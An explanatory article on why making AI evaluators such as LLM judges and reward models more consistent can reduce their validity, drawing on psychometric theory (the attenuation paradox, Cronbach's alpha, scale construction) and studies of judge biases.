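# When optimizing AI evaluators for consistency undermines what they measure

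## What do consistency and validity mean for an AI evaluator?

An AI evaluator is a model that scores or compares the outputs of other AI models. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers now use evaluators for much of the testing and training of language models. An evaluator is a measuring instrument, like an exam or a personality test. Its users want it to be consistent, meaning that repeating a measurement gives the same result, and valid, meaning that the result tracks the quality they care about.

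An evaluator can be perfectly consistent without being valid. For example, one that always picks the first of two answers will return the same verdict every time it sees the same pair in the same order, but that verdict carries no information about the answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) describe this imaginary case in *Reliability without Validity* and report milder versions of it in real models. Of the sixteen models they tested for both consistency and bias, two (Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored above 0.95 out of 1 for repeating their verdicts but were strongly biased by the position of the answers. When every pair appears in both orders, the first-listed answer should win half the time. Its win rate was 19 percentage points away from half with Qwen 3 8B but only 0.2 points away with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the fault lies with particular models and not with the whole method.

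### What evaluators take in and give out

A judge is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate outputs. It receives a question, one or two answers, and an instruction about what to decide. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) explains that a judge comparing two answers returns A, B or a tie, while a judge evaluating a single answer returns a score, such as a number from 1 to 10. Public rankings such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use pairwise judges. *ELSPR* (2025) describes the procedure, in which a strong language model compares different models' answers to a fixed set of questions, two at a time, and its choices determine the models' ranking.

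A reward model gives an answer to a question a single score, and a training algorithm then adjusts another model so that its answers score higher. Developers usually build a reward model by fitting it to a large set of recorded preferences between answers. They can also use it to select the highest-scoring of many generated answers. A generative reward model writes a critique before it gives its verdict. It works much like a judge, but its verdict is used for training, so its errors have different effects. If a judge overrates long answers, some models rank too high on a leaderboard, but if a reward model does, the next model learns to write long answers.

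An evaluator's construct is whatever it is supposed to measure, such as correctness, helpfulness, or the quality of an essay. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, point out that people cannot observe a construct directly and have to infer it from things they can observe. They summarize reliability as "can it be repeated?" and validity as "is it right?", two questions they borrow from earlier work.

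### Five checks that share a name

Errors are either noise, which changes from one reading to the next, or bias, which repeats. A wrong answer key in an exam causes bias, because everyone who uses it marks the same correct answers wrong every time. The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* counts such systematic errors against validity, not reliability.

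Researchers use "consistency" for at least five different checks on a judge, and these differ in which errors they can catch.

| Check | Example | What a failure can reveal | A bad judge that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (self-consistency) | The same prompt, sent twice, gets the same winner | Noise only | Always picks the first answer |
| Order swap | The two answers trade places and the same answer still wins | Position bias, noise | Always picks the longer answer |
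| Rewording | "Factually correct?" becomes "accurate?" and the verdict stands | Dependence on phrasing, noise | Always picks the longer answer |
| Transitivity | X beats Y, Y beats Z, and X beats Z | Noise, some biases | Ranks answers by length |
| Inter-judge agreement | Two different models pick the same winner | Biases the judges do not share, noise | Two judges that both favour length |

Asking a judge the same question repeatedly is the weakest check of its consistency, and the result is the easiest to improve. Yagubyan put 29 questions to two small OpenAI models fifty times each and found that, on average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same question. On one question the figure was 56%. These figures probably overstate the inconsistency in ordinary use, because Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, ran the judges at a setting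 that makes their output vary, and shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so the figures include some position bias as well as random variation. Reducing the randomness made the judges less inconsistent but didn't eliminate the problem.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how much rewording an instruction changes AI judges' decisions. It tested twenty-five judges on 880 human-labeled items across four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, rating a summary's coherence on a five-point scale, choosing which of two passages better answers a query, and choosing which of two responses people preferred. Each judge saw each item under two differently worded instructions for the same decision, and also saw an identical instruction twice. Because a judge can give different answers even to identical prompts, the study counted only the extra disagreement as the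 effect of rewording. This effect averaged 18.1 percentage points for coherence, 5.7 for factuality, 4.5 for preference and 3.4 for relevance. Judges from the same vendor tend to resemble each other, and after the analysis accounted for this, only the effects for coherence and factuality were clearly above 2 points, which the study had set as the smallest effect worth caring about. Much of the coherence effect comes from using a five-point scale, since merging the ratings into "high" and "low" reduced it to 7.4 points.

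A judge can give the same rating on every repeat and still change its ratings when the wording changes. Llama 3 8B gave the same coherence rating on every repeat, but on only 67% of items after a change of wording. Subtracting agreement after rewording from agreement on repeats can make a very noisy judge look insensitive to wording, because its agreement on repeats is already low and has little room to fall. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore set aside any result where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

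A judge can get a perfect score on their measure while being wrong on every item, as long as it is wrong in the same way under both wordings. They intended this because they treat correctness as a separate question. An earlier version of the benchmark, since withdrawn, accidentally mixed up consistency and correctness. It always listed the correct answer first in its pairwise tasks, so the judge in the opening example that always picks the first answer would have looked both perfectly consistent and perfectly accurate.

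A transitivity check applies to a set of comparisons rather than a single one. The always-first judge can fail it. If it sees X then Y, Y then Z, and Z then X, it prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which is a cycle. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo produced more cycles when the models under comparison were close in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced more of them throughout, apparently because it could not tell the answers apart and fell back on its biases. Cycles can therefore be a symptom of bias, but their absence is much weaker evidence that a judge is sound. A reward model that gives each answer one number can never produce a cycle, whatever the number tracks, because numbers always fall in order. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found mixed evidence on whether better judges are more transitive.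 GPT-4o was more transitive than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, but letting a judge reason in writing before it compared two answers made it more accurate and less transitive.

Checking whether judges agree can expose a bias that one has and another lacks. Yagubyan's two models agreed on 76% of questions, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, where 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This check cannot detect a bias the judges share, and models trained on similar data may share many. *RoPoLL* (2026) found that the correlations among thirteen judges averaged 0.49 on each of two datasets labelled by people and 0.71 on a third whose reference labels came from GPT-4. It suggests that judges trained on similar rubrics converge on similar scores. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this is a guess, but if it is right, the judges agreed most where they already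 had the most in common. Jacobs and Wallach warn of the same problem outside AI judging. Scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend may correlate well with one another because they all count arrests instead of crimes.

All five checks test whether a verdict stays the same after a change that shouldn't matter. A judge also needs to change its verdict when the answer gets worse, and none of the checks test for that.

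### Reliability and the ceiling on validity

Psychometrics, the theory of mental testing, puts consistency on a single scale. Write an observed score $X$ as $T + E$, where $T$ is the average score an item would get over endless repeats and $E$ is the noise in one reading. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would recur:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(E)}$$

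Some of the literature on AI judges uses "reliability" more broadly than psychometrics does. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), for example, also includes accuracy and resistance to bias under the term. In the narrower psychometric sense, the true score $T$ contains everything that repeats, including bias.

Reliability is a ratio, so it also depends on the answers being scored. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu then measured the marks' internal consistency, meaning how strongly the items of one test correlate with each other, using the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes/no items. The coefficient was 0.522, almost the same as the 0.523 for error-free marks. In simulation, a judge with a constant error rate of 4.72% scored from 0.01 to 0.68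 depending only on how widely the answers varied in quality. Repeated errors can also raise the coefficient. It would have averaged 0.470 if Haiku's mistakes had been random, but they clustered, and the coefficient can't distinguish clustered mistakes from signal. Zhu's objection that the answers help determine the coefficient undercuts the rule of thumb in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which accepts a related reliability figure above 0.7 and treats a low one as a sign that a model is unfit to judge.

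Validity, in the simple form that allows calculation, is the correlation between scores and the construct $C$. If the noise is unrelated to the construct, a line of algebra gives

$$\text{corr}(X, C) = \sqrt{\text{reliability}} \times \text{corr}(T, C)$$

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) gives the example of a test with reliability 0.40, whose scores can correlate at most 0.63 with what it measures, no matter how well designed the test is otherwise.

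Researchers cannot measure the construct directly, so they correlate the judge's scores with those of human experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects thirteen such correlations, which range from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. The experts' scores are noisy too, which further lowers the correlation a judge can reach. According to Kline (2020), in *Psychometrics*, the highest correlation to expect between two sets of scores is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.30 allow no more than 0.49. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of AI judges that score work tasks from different occupations, estimated the reliability of its human averages per occupation at 0.093. Even a judge that gave every occupation its true value could then be expected to correlate only about 0.30 with those averages. The audit adds that this figure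 depends on the assumptions of the theory, and the reliability estimate behind it is itself uncertain.

Consistency sets a ceiling on validity, which is a good reason to want it. A judge that flips its verdicts at random cannot measure anything well, and removing the flips always helps if nothing else changes. But a consistent judge can still measure badly. Lin's example is a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same maximum reading every time and is little help in finding the water's temperature. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that judges with high scores on the standard agreement statistics can still lead a significance test to report differences between systems that do not exist. For most of those statistics, on rating-scale data, this risk can be worst when agreement is high.

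A consistent evaluator can clearly still be wrong. The open question is how optimizing for consistency affects validity. When developers select a judge for its consistency, or train it to match its own majority verdict, reliability goes up. If $\text{corr}(T, C)$, the correlation between the repeatable part of the score and the construct, stays the same, validity rises too. But if the evaluator becomes more consistent by relying on features that are easy to score the same way every time, such as length or format, that correlation falls, and validity rises or falls depending on which change has the larger effect. Test theorists encountered a version of this problem, called the attenuation paradox, long before language models existed.

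The formula shows how far the link must weaken to cancel a gain in reliability. Suppose the link starts at 0.70. If reliability doubles from 0.40 to 0.80, the link would have to fall to about 0.50 to cancel the gain. If reliability rises from 0.90 to 0.95, a fall to 0.68 is enough. Many judges are already near the high end of the reliability scale, at least on plain repetition. In *JudgeSense*, the judge agreed with itself at least 99% of the time in a third of the combinations of judge and task.

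## How can a more reliable test be a less valid one?

In test theory, the attenuation paradox is that, past a certain point, changes that make a test more reliable also make it less valid. Attenuation is the weakening of a correlation by noise, so removing noise should strengthen the correlation between a test's scores and its construct, and at first it does. The American psychologist Jane Loevinger named the paradox in 1954. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) quotes her definition, in which a property of a test is paradoxical if more of it does not always bring more validity. Loevinger thought it reasonable to demand that the most basic concept of test theory not be paradoxical, and pointed out that reliability is paradoxical.

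The problem had appeared nine years earlier, in work on how to make tests as reliable as possible. In *The Relation of Item Difficulty and Inter-Item Correlation to Test Variance*, Gulliksen (1945) proved that a test becomes more reliable as its items, or individual questions, correlate more strongly and become more similar in difficulty. An item's difficulty is the share of people who get it right. To maximize both reliability and the spread of scores, a test builder should therefore use highly correlated items that are equally difficult, with about half the people getting each one right.

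Gulliksen also saw that this recipe leads to a test on which half the people score zero and the other half get everything right, because that is when the spread of scores is greatest. Such scores are obviously bad for most purposes, but the test theory of the time gave no reason to reject them. According to Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, Gulliksen left the problem out of a 1950 textbook on test theory, and later textbooks did the same.

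### How a hundred items become one

Suppose a test has 100 equally hard arithmetic questions, and an average person has a 50% chance of getting each one right. People sometimes slip up or get lucky, so someone slightly above average might get 55 right and someone much better might get 80. Their scores differ only because neither person is certain to get any given question right or wrong.

As each question becomes a more reliable sign of ability, the person slightly above average passes more of them, and the much better person soon passes nearly all. At the extreme, everyone above average passes every question and everyone below average fails every question. Someone just above average and a prodigy both score 100, and would again tomorrow. The test is perfectly reliable, but a person's result on one question predicts their results on the other 99, so all hundred questions together show only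 whether that person is in the top or bottom half.

### Tucker's hundred-item test

Tucker (1946), in *Maximum validity of a test with equivalent items*, worked out how validity changes as a test approaches that extreme. He assumed that ability is normally distributed and that the chance of passing an item rises with ability along an S-shaped curve, the cumulative normal distribution. He also assumed that all items are interchangeable and that a person's answers to any two items are related only through ability. Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, gives general formulas for the same kind of test, limited to questions that people cannot get right by guessing.

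Let $\rho$ be the correlation between ability and the underlying tendency to pass an item. When half the people pass each item, the correlation between the right-or-wrong marks on any two items is

$$\varphi = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho^2)$$

Because the items are interchangeable, a second item amounts to asking the first one again, so $\varphi$ is also the reliability of a single item. For a test of $n$ items,

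$$\text{reliability} = \frac{n\varphi}{1+(n-1)\varphi} \qquad \text{validity} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{\rho\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\varphi}}$$

The factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.80, is the correlation between ability and an error-free record of which half each person belongs to. If $\rho$ and $\varphi$ both reach 1, the number of items cancels out and validity is 0.80, however long the test. With 100 items the formulas give these values:

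| Item–ability correlation ρ | Inter-item correlation φ | Reliability | Validity | corr(T, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.999 |
| 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.967 | 0.973 | 0.989 |
| 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.977 |
| 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.990 | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.996 | 0.895 | 0.897 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Validity peaks when $\varphi$ is about 0.23. This agrees with Tucker's published result that the best inter-item correlation for a hundred-item test is below 0.3.

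Validity, in the last column, is the correlation between ability and the repeatable part of the score, multiplied by the square root of reliability. As $\varphi$ goes from 0.23 to 0.71, the square root of reliability rises by less than 0.02, because it was already close to 1, while the correlation with ability drops by 0.09. The table also shows that a test with reliability 0.87 can have validity 0.93, so the old rule repeated by Lin, that no measure can be more valid than it is reliable, holds only if reliability is replaced by its square root.

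Validity rises steeply with item reliability until it peaks, and only then falls, so Engelhard's summary of Tucker's analysis as showing that increasing reliability must lead to decreasing validity is too strong. According to Engelhard, Tucker was amazed at how low the best item reliabilities were but still thought it safer for them to be too high than too low. The formulas support this advice. Validity falls from 0.97 to 0.87 if $\varphi$ is 0.2 below its best value, but only to 0.96 if it is 0.2 above. A test whose items have no reliability has no validity, while one with perfectly reliable items still has a validity of 0.80.

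The $\varphi$ at which validity peaks also falls as the test gets longer, from about 0.47 for ten items to 0.11 for a thousand. On a test with one item, making the item more reliable always makes it more valid, because a single right-or-wrong mark has no intermediate scores to lose.

Varying the difficulty of the questions can prevent the loss. If 100 error-free questions range in difficulty so that 1% of people fail the easiest, 2% fail the next, and so on, the total score gives each person's percentile, which correlates 0.98 with ability. Cronbach's alpha for this test is 0.99. The error-free test with equally hard questions has a higher alpha, 1.00, but a validity of only 0.80. A test builder who chose by alpha would therefore pick the much less valid test.

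F. B. Davis, another critic of the paradox, argued in 1952 that high item reliability and efficient measurement were compatible. The graded test supports this, but only because its items vary in difficulty. With ordinary, noisier items, it is usually better to make them all equally difficult. Lord compared five hypothetical hundred-item tests whose items had a $\rho$ of 0.45. The test with equally difficult items separated people best at every level of ability within 2.5 standard deviations of the average, a range that covers about 99% of people.

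### Does a better coefficient remove the paradox?

An ordinary correlation measures how closely a straight line fits. As items become more reliable, the relation between ability and score bends into an S, flat for people of low or high ability and steep in the middle. Part of the fall in validity therefore occurs because a straight line fits the relation poorly. Lord showed that with a curve instead of a line, the correlation of score on ability equals the square root of reliability. By that measure there is no paradox, since the correlation rises whenever reliability does.

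But this curve predicts scores from ability, and test users need to predict ability from scores. When everyone scores either 0 or 100, ability determines the score exactly, but the score shows only whether a person is in the top or bottom half. The correlation when predicting ability from scores is 0.80, whatever curve is used. Lord (1954) insisted on a curvilinear coefficient in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, a reply to Loevinger, but found that it only narrows the range in which the paradox occurs.

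Lord also argued that people greatly exaggerated how often the paradox occurs in real achievement and aptitude tests, and the 1952 monograph has some evidence for this. When $\rho$ is 0.71, every total from 0 to 100 is equally common, and above that value scores pile up at the two ends. Lord remarked that real items seldom correlate so strongly with ability. In the monograph's data, from 136 people who answered 28 mathematics questions, $\rho^2$ averaged about 0.27. The peak is at 0.35 for a hundred-item test and higher for shorter tests, so these questions were not reliable enough to produce the paradox.

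Validity starts to fall before scores pile up at the ends, however. It peaks when $\rho$ is 0.59, where scores still form a single broad hump in the middle. By the time scores spread out evenly, validity has dropped only slightly, from 0.973 to 0.968. A test builder who watched only for scores bunching at zero and full marks would therefore miss only this small early loss.

Lord's deeper objection was to summarizing a test with a single validity coefficient, because it averages over people the test measures well and people it measures badly. Lord proposed an index of discriminating power at each level of ability. The index divides the rate at which the average score rises with ability by the spread of scores among people of the same ability.

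For the hundred-item tests in the table, raising $\rho$ from 0.59 to 0.95 increases the index from 5.9 to 23.9 for people of average ability. The index falls from 5.3 to 3.6 for people one standard deviation from the average, and from 3.9 to less than 0.01 for people two standard deviations away. The test becomes about four times as good at distinguishing people just above average from those just below, but useless for distinguishing a very good candidate from an outstanding one.

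Whether this is a loss depends on what the test is for. If an examiner only wants to pass the top half and fail the rest, scores that pile up at the two ends are ideal, because few people land near the pass mark. But an examiner who wants to rank people, or to find the best few, needs scores that show finer differences between them.

### The same effect with unchanged items

Reliability can also rise without any change to the test, because the people taking it vary more in ability. Linacre (1996), in *True-Score Reliability or Rasch Validity?*, simulated a test of 40 right-or-wrong items using the Rasch model, in which the log-odds of passing an item are the person's ability minus the item's difficulty, in units called logits. A thousand simulated groups of 114 people took the same items, whose difficulties were spread evenly over two logits. The standard deviation of ability within a group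 ranged from almost zero to ten logits.

Validity followed the square root of reliability over most of the range, but dropped when reliability was high. The usual reliability coefficient rose steadily as the groups became more varied, while the correlation between raw scores and true ability levelled off and began to fall once the standard deviation of ability passed two logits. More and more people were getting every item right or every item wrong. Linacre sums up the result as "We know more and more about less and less," and notes that Sitgreaves had found the same thing in 1961 with the normal curve that Tucker used. In Tucker's model, doubling the spread of ability changes $\rho$ exactly as much as doubling the steepness of every item's curve.

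Rasch measurement deals with part of the problem by converting each raw score into an estimate of ability on a scale that is stretched at both ends. On a test of 100 equally hard items, the step from 98 to 99 correct counts for about 18 times as much as the step from 50 to 51. In Linacre's simulation, the validity of the converted scores rose until the standard deviation reached three logits. Then it fell too, because no conversion can separate people who all have full marks. The Rasch version of the reliability coefficient stopped rising at about two logits and slowly declined. It treats perfect and zero scores as very imprecise, whereas the usual coefficient treats them as free of error.

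Linacre generated the data from the Rasch model, so the simulation shows how the conversion performs under ideal conditions. Real answers may not fit the model as well.

In 1956, according to Engelhard, Lloyd Humphreys proposed a different solution: he rejected the assumption that equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability, and developed a theory in which scores only rank people. This theory removes the paradox but has anomalies of its own. Ranking cannot separate people with tied scores, and the most reliable version of Tucker's test produces ties.

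### What carries over to AI evaluators

The closest parallel is a judge that runs many times on the same answer, decides each time whether it passes, and reports the share of passes. In Tucker's terms, the answer is the test taker and each verdict is an item. If the judge's verdicts vary most on borderline answers, the share of passes shows how far an answer is from the passing threshold. A judge that gives the same verdict every time can only report 0% or 100%, so its score doesn't show that distance.

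If half of all answers pass in this case, the formulas imply that the average of 100 runs tracks quality best when any two runs agree 61% of the time. For ten runs, the best agreement rate is 74%. With perfect agreement, validity falls to 0.80 for either number of runs. But if the developer runs the judge only once, more consistency always improves validity. On a single run, a judge whose runs agree 61% of the time would have a validity of only 0.47, compared with 0.80 for a perfectly consistent one. Making a judge more consistent can therefore help a developer who uses single verdicts and harm one who averages them.

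Whether making a judge more consistent makes it less valid depends on why its verdicts vary. If it flips 10% of its verdicts at random, regardless of how good the answers are, the flips contain no information about quality. Averaging repeated verdicts then shows only which verdict the judge usually gives, so a developer loses nothing by removing the flips.

The paradox is harder to dismiss for AI judges than for real test items, which Lord could argue are seldom reliable enough for it to matter. *JudgeSense* often found 99% self-agreement. For a yes-or-no verdict that half the answers pass, this corresponds to a $\varphi$ of 0.98, far above any value in Lord's mathematics questions. At that level, running the judge again adds almost nothing. *JudgeSense* did not test what happens to averaged verdicts, so the comparison rests on the model.

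Numerical scores can lose gradation in the same way. If a judge gives ten out of ten to every competent answer, its scores for strong models will repeat perfectly. Lord observed the same thing in exams, where the error of measurement is smallest for people who are almost sure to get zero or full marks, and these are the people the test separates worst. A developer who checks repeatability only on the outputs of strong models may find it excellent in a judge that cannot rank them. Saturated scores also matter in training, because a model that already gets full marks cannot raise its score by improving.

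Zhu found that more varied answers raise a judge's reliability coefficient, but Linacre's simulation shows that the coefficient can rise while the judge becomes less able to place the answers at either end of the range.

Benchmarks for AI models face a similar choice, since many consist of questions that a model either passes or fails. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the correlations between questions to look for faulty ones. If the chance of passing every question rises with a single underlying ability, no two questions can be negatively correlated, so a question that correlates negatively with the others is worth reviewing. The attenuation paradox is no reason to avoid this check, but it is a reason not to go further and keep only the most highly correlated questions, especially if they are all equally hard.

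The paradox does not support the worry that consistent evaluators rely on surface features such as length. In Tucker's model, every item measures ability, and the items have nothing else in common. Validity falls because people of different ability get the same score. A judge with this problem gives good and excellent answers the same mark but does not systematically rank worse answers above better ones, whereas a judge that rewards length does so whenever the worse answer is longer. Graded criteria, or a scale with more room at the top, can restore the distinctions that a pass mark erased, but they would only make a length-based judge measure length more finely.

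## Why do test builders warn against items that all agree?

Unlike the items in Tucker's model, real test items can share a topic or wording as well as the construct, and this overlap alone may make the answers agree. A test builder who keeps the items that agree best may end up with several versions of one question, which cover only a small part of the construct. Psychologists who write personality questionnaires have warned about this for decades. An AI judge that scores an answer on several criteria and adds the scores is the same kind of test, with the criteria as its items.

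### Internal consistency and Cronbach's alpha

The usual measure of internal consistency, Cronbach's alpha, is named after the American psychologist Lee Cronbach, who wrote about it in 1951. If a test has $k$ items with equally spread-out scores, and the average correlation between two items is $r_{ii}$, then

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r_{ii}}{1+(k-1)\,r_{ii}}$$

This is the formula for the reliability of Tucker's test, whose items were interchangeable. When items differ, alpha can be a poor guide to whether people would get the same scores again. *Enhancing Predictive Power by Unamalgamating Multi-item Scales* (Trafimow, Hyman and Kostyk, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a "personal profile" that adds up the digits in a person's street address, the letters in their surname and the number of their birth month. These three numbers hardly correlate, so alpha is close to zero, yet nearly everyone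 would get the same total a month later.

Real questionnaires show a milder version of this. *Measurement*, a handbook chapter by Revelle and Garner, reports on 472 people who took the Eysenck Personality Inventory twice, several weeks apart. The inventory's nine-item lie scale, meant to detect people who describe themselves too favourably, had an alpha of only 0.40, but scores from the two sittings correlated at 0.66.

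Alpha rises with both the number of items and the correlation between them. Thirty-two items with an average correlation of 0.2 give an alpha of 0.89, while two items with a correlation of 0.9 give 0.95. A test builder who needs a short test and a high alpha therefore has a strong incentive to write items that are nearly the same.

### Near-duplicates and bloated specifics

*Constructing Validity* (Clark and Watson, 1995), a guide to writing psychological scales, shows how easy it is to raise alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a scale's items. Its example has three items, about feeling uncomfortable at parties, uneasy at large gatherings and anxious at big social events. Almost everyone will agree with all three or with none, so the second and third raise alpha but add almost no information.

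Items that paraphrase one another can produce what the psychologist Raymond Cattell called a "bloated specific". Answers to any item vary partly for reasons specific to that item. For example, some people dislike parties only because of the noise. In a varied test, these reasons differ from item to item, so their effects mostly cancel out in the total score. When the items are paraphrases, the same reason affects all of them, and its effects add up until they can look like a broad trait in a statistical analysis. Gregory Boyle argued in 1991 that "internal consistency" is a misleading name for what alpha measures, since a high value may only mean that a scale repeats the same question.

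Newer studies examine the wording of the items. *Evaluating Item Content and Scale Characteristics Using a Pretrained Neural Network Model* (2024) analysed 386 published scales and found that numerical summaries of what the items mean help to predict a scale's alpha. In *Grammatical Redundancy in Scales* (2024), Alley, Kadolkar and colleagues distinguish items that share a concept, which a scale needs, from items that share a sentence structure. They argue that near-identical wording lets even very short scales pass the usual reliability cutoffs while leaving out parts of the construct. They propose measuring the similarity of wording with indices from linguistics before anyone answers the questions. According to the paper, test builders can reduce this repetition without giving up good results on the traditional statistics, so at least some of the apparent conflict between alpha and coverage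 is avoidable.

Items can also agree for reasons unrelated to the intended construct. Clark and Watson found that almost any item containing a negative mood word, such as "worry" or "upset", partly measures neuroticism, the general tendency to feel bad. A scale with several such items mainly measures neuroticism, whatever it is called. Its items will correlate well, so the mistake won't show up in its alpha. Clark and Watson recommend giving people a set of neuroticism items alongside the scale and checking whether the two sets separate in a factor analysis, which sorts items into groups that vary together.

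Selecting items by how well they correlate can produce a narrow test even when nobody writes paraphrased items. Clark and Watson compare two scales of negative mood. One asks about feeling scared, angry, guilty, sad and scornful, and the other about feeling scared, fearful, anxious, worried and nervous. The second scale has a higher alpha because its words are closer in meaning, but the first is a better measure of negative mood in general. Someone who started with all nine words and kept the five that correlated best would probably arrive at the second scale. Later analysis could not repair that scale, because statistics can reveal weak items but not missing ones.

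Clark and Watson treat this as a case of the attenuation paradox, but the loss differs from the one in Tucker's test. Scores on the fear scale can distinguish finely between people and still rank them wrongly on negative mood.

### How strongly should items correlate?

Neuendorf's *Internal Consistency Reliability* quotes a 1986 rule of thumb from Stephen Briggs and Jonathan Cheek that the best average correlation between items is between 0.2 and 0.4. Clark and Watson allow a wider range, from 0.15 to 0.50, because the right value depends on how broad the construct is. They suggest 0.15 to 0.20 for a broad trait such as extraversion and 0.40 to 0.50 for a narrow one such as talkativeness.

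Test builders who give this warning still think a scale with an alpha below 0.80 needs revision, but they see no need to push alpha much higher than that. By the formula, four items are enough to reach 0.80 if they correlate 0.50 with each other, but 23 are needed if they correlate 0.15. A broad scale therefore needs more questions, and a developer who is allowed only five will find it hard to achieve both breadth and an alpha of 0.80.

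A scale can have an acceptable average correlation between its items even if it measures two unrelated things. Clark and Watson cite an artificial example by Jose Cortina with 18 items in two groups of nine. Items in the same group correlate 0.50, and items from different groups do not correlate at all. The average correlation is about 0.24, within the recommended range, and alpha is 0.85. But the total score combines two unrelated quantities, so someone who is high on one and low on the other can get the same score as someone who is average on both.

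Clark and Watson therefore want almost every correlation between items, not just the average, to fall between 0.15 and 0.50 and close to the others. They want the items to measure one underlying thing, which is called unidimensionality, and in their 2019 update of the guide they still preferred this to internal consistency.

### The arithmetic of adding items up

Suppose a test builder wants the total of $k$ items to predict some criterion, such as an expert's rating. Each item correlates $r_{iy}$ with the criterion, and any two items correlate $r_{ii}$. If each item has a variance of 1, the total's covariance with the criterion is $k\,r_{iy}$. The variance of the total is $k$, plus $r_{ii}$ for each of the $k(k-1)$ ordered pairs of different items. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the total gives

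$$\text{validity} = \frac{k\,r_{iy}}{\sqrt{k+k(k-1)\,r_{ii}}}$$

The correlation between items appears only in the denominator, so if nothing else changes, validity falls as the items become more alike. For ten items that each correlate 0.3 with the criterion, the formulas give these values:

| Inter-item correlation | Alpha | Validity | Validity ÷ √alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
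| 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If alpha is used as the reliability, the last column is the correlation between the repeatable part of the score and the construct. It equals $r_{iy}/\sqrt{r_{ii}}$, which is also the upper limit on validity, however many such items the test has. When the items correlate 0.6 with each other, that limit is 0.39.

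The top row shows where the loss comes from. If two items each correlate 0.3 with the criterion and have nothing else in common, they will correlate 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, with each other. Any correlation above that comes from something else the items share, such as phrasing or mood. Adding the items together cancels their separate errors but not the errors they share.

All of this assumes that $r_{iy}$ stays at 0.3 as the items become more alike. That is reasonable if a test builder replaces varied items with paraphrases that are individually just as good, but wrong if the items agree more because they have become less noisy, as when someone rewrites confusing questions. Reducing noise strengthens an item's correlation with the criterion as well as with other items. If less noise alone raised $r_{ii}$ from 0.2 to 0.6, each item's correlation with the criterion would rise from 0.30 to 0.52,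 and the validity of the total from 0.57 to 0.65.

If the items' own validity rises above the break-even point of 0.45, the more consistent test is also the more valid one. Test builders can't tell from a higher alpha alone whether a test has improved. They also have to check whether the individual items have become better predictors.

### Evidence from personality questionnaires

Ursula Athenstaedt's data on everyday activities and gender, which Revelle and Garner reproduce, show the benefit of mixing items. Sewing on buttons, making beds and ironing correlate strongly with each other. So do changing fuses, shovelling snow and doing repairs, but the two groups barely correlate. Each activity correlates about 0.6 with gender, positively for one group and negatively for the other.

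Using these figures in the formula gives the three items on sewing, bed-making and ironing an alpha of 0.84, and their total correlates 0.70 with gender. Adding three more items of the same kind would raise alpha to 0.91 but the correlation only to 0.73. Adding the repair, fuse and snow items instead, scored in reverse, lowers alpha to 0.71 but raises the correlation to 0.93. Correlations between actual scores would probably be lower, because the published figures appear to be adjusted for the coarseness of the answer options.

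Revelle and Garner (2024), in *Alternative metaphors for validity*, argue that psychologists who want to predict something should use "fishing nets" (broad, loosely related sets of items) instead of "spears". They say less internally consistent scales were more valid for gender, environmental attitudes and views on gun control. Their main data come from more than 200,000 volunteers who answered random selections of questions from a large pool. They compared five broad personality traits, 27 narrower ones and short sets of items picked for their correlation with the outcome, and tested all of them on people whose answers were not used in the fitting. The table shows how well each set of predictors correlated with the outcomes.

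| Predictors | Gun control | Interest in science | Environmental behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five broad traits | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 27 narrower traits | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Best 5 items | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Best 20 items | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

These results only partly support the slogan. The hand-picked items clearly beat the 27 traits only on gun control. They tied on environmental behaviour, using 20 questions where the traits use 135, and lost on interest in science. On gun control, prediction was best with just two items, which asked whether people tend to vote for liberal candidates and whether they tend to vote for conservative ones. That is close to asking one question twice, so the most successful predictor in the study was a narrow set of similar items. For the other two outcomes, prediction peaked at about thirty items, which fits the argument for varied items better.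 The comparison also changes two things at once, because only the short sets were chosen for their validity.

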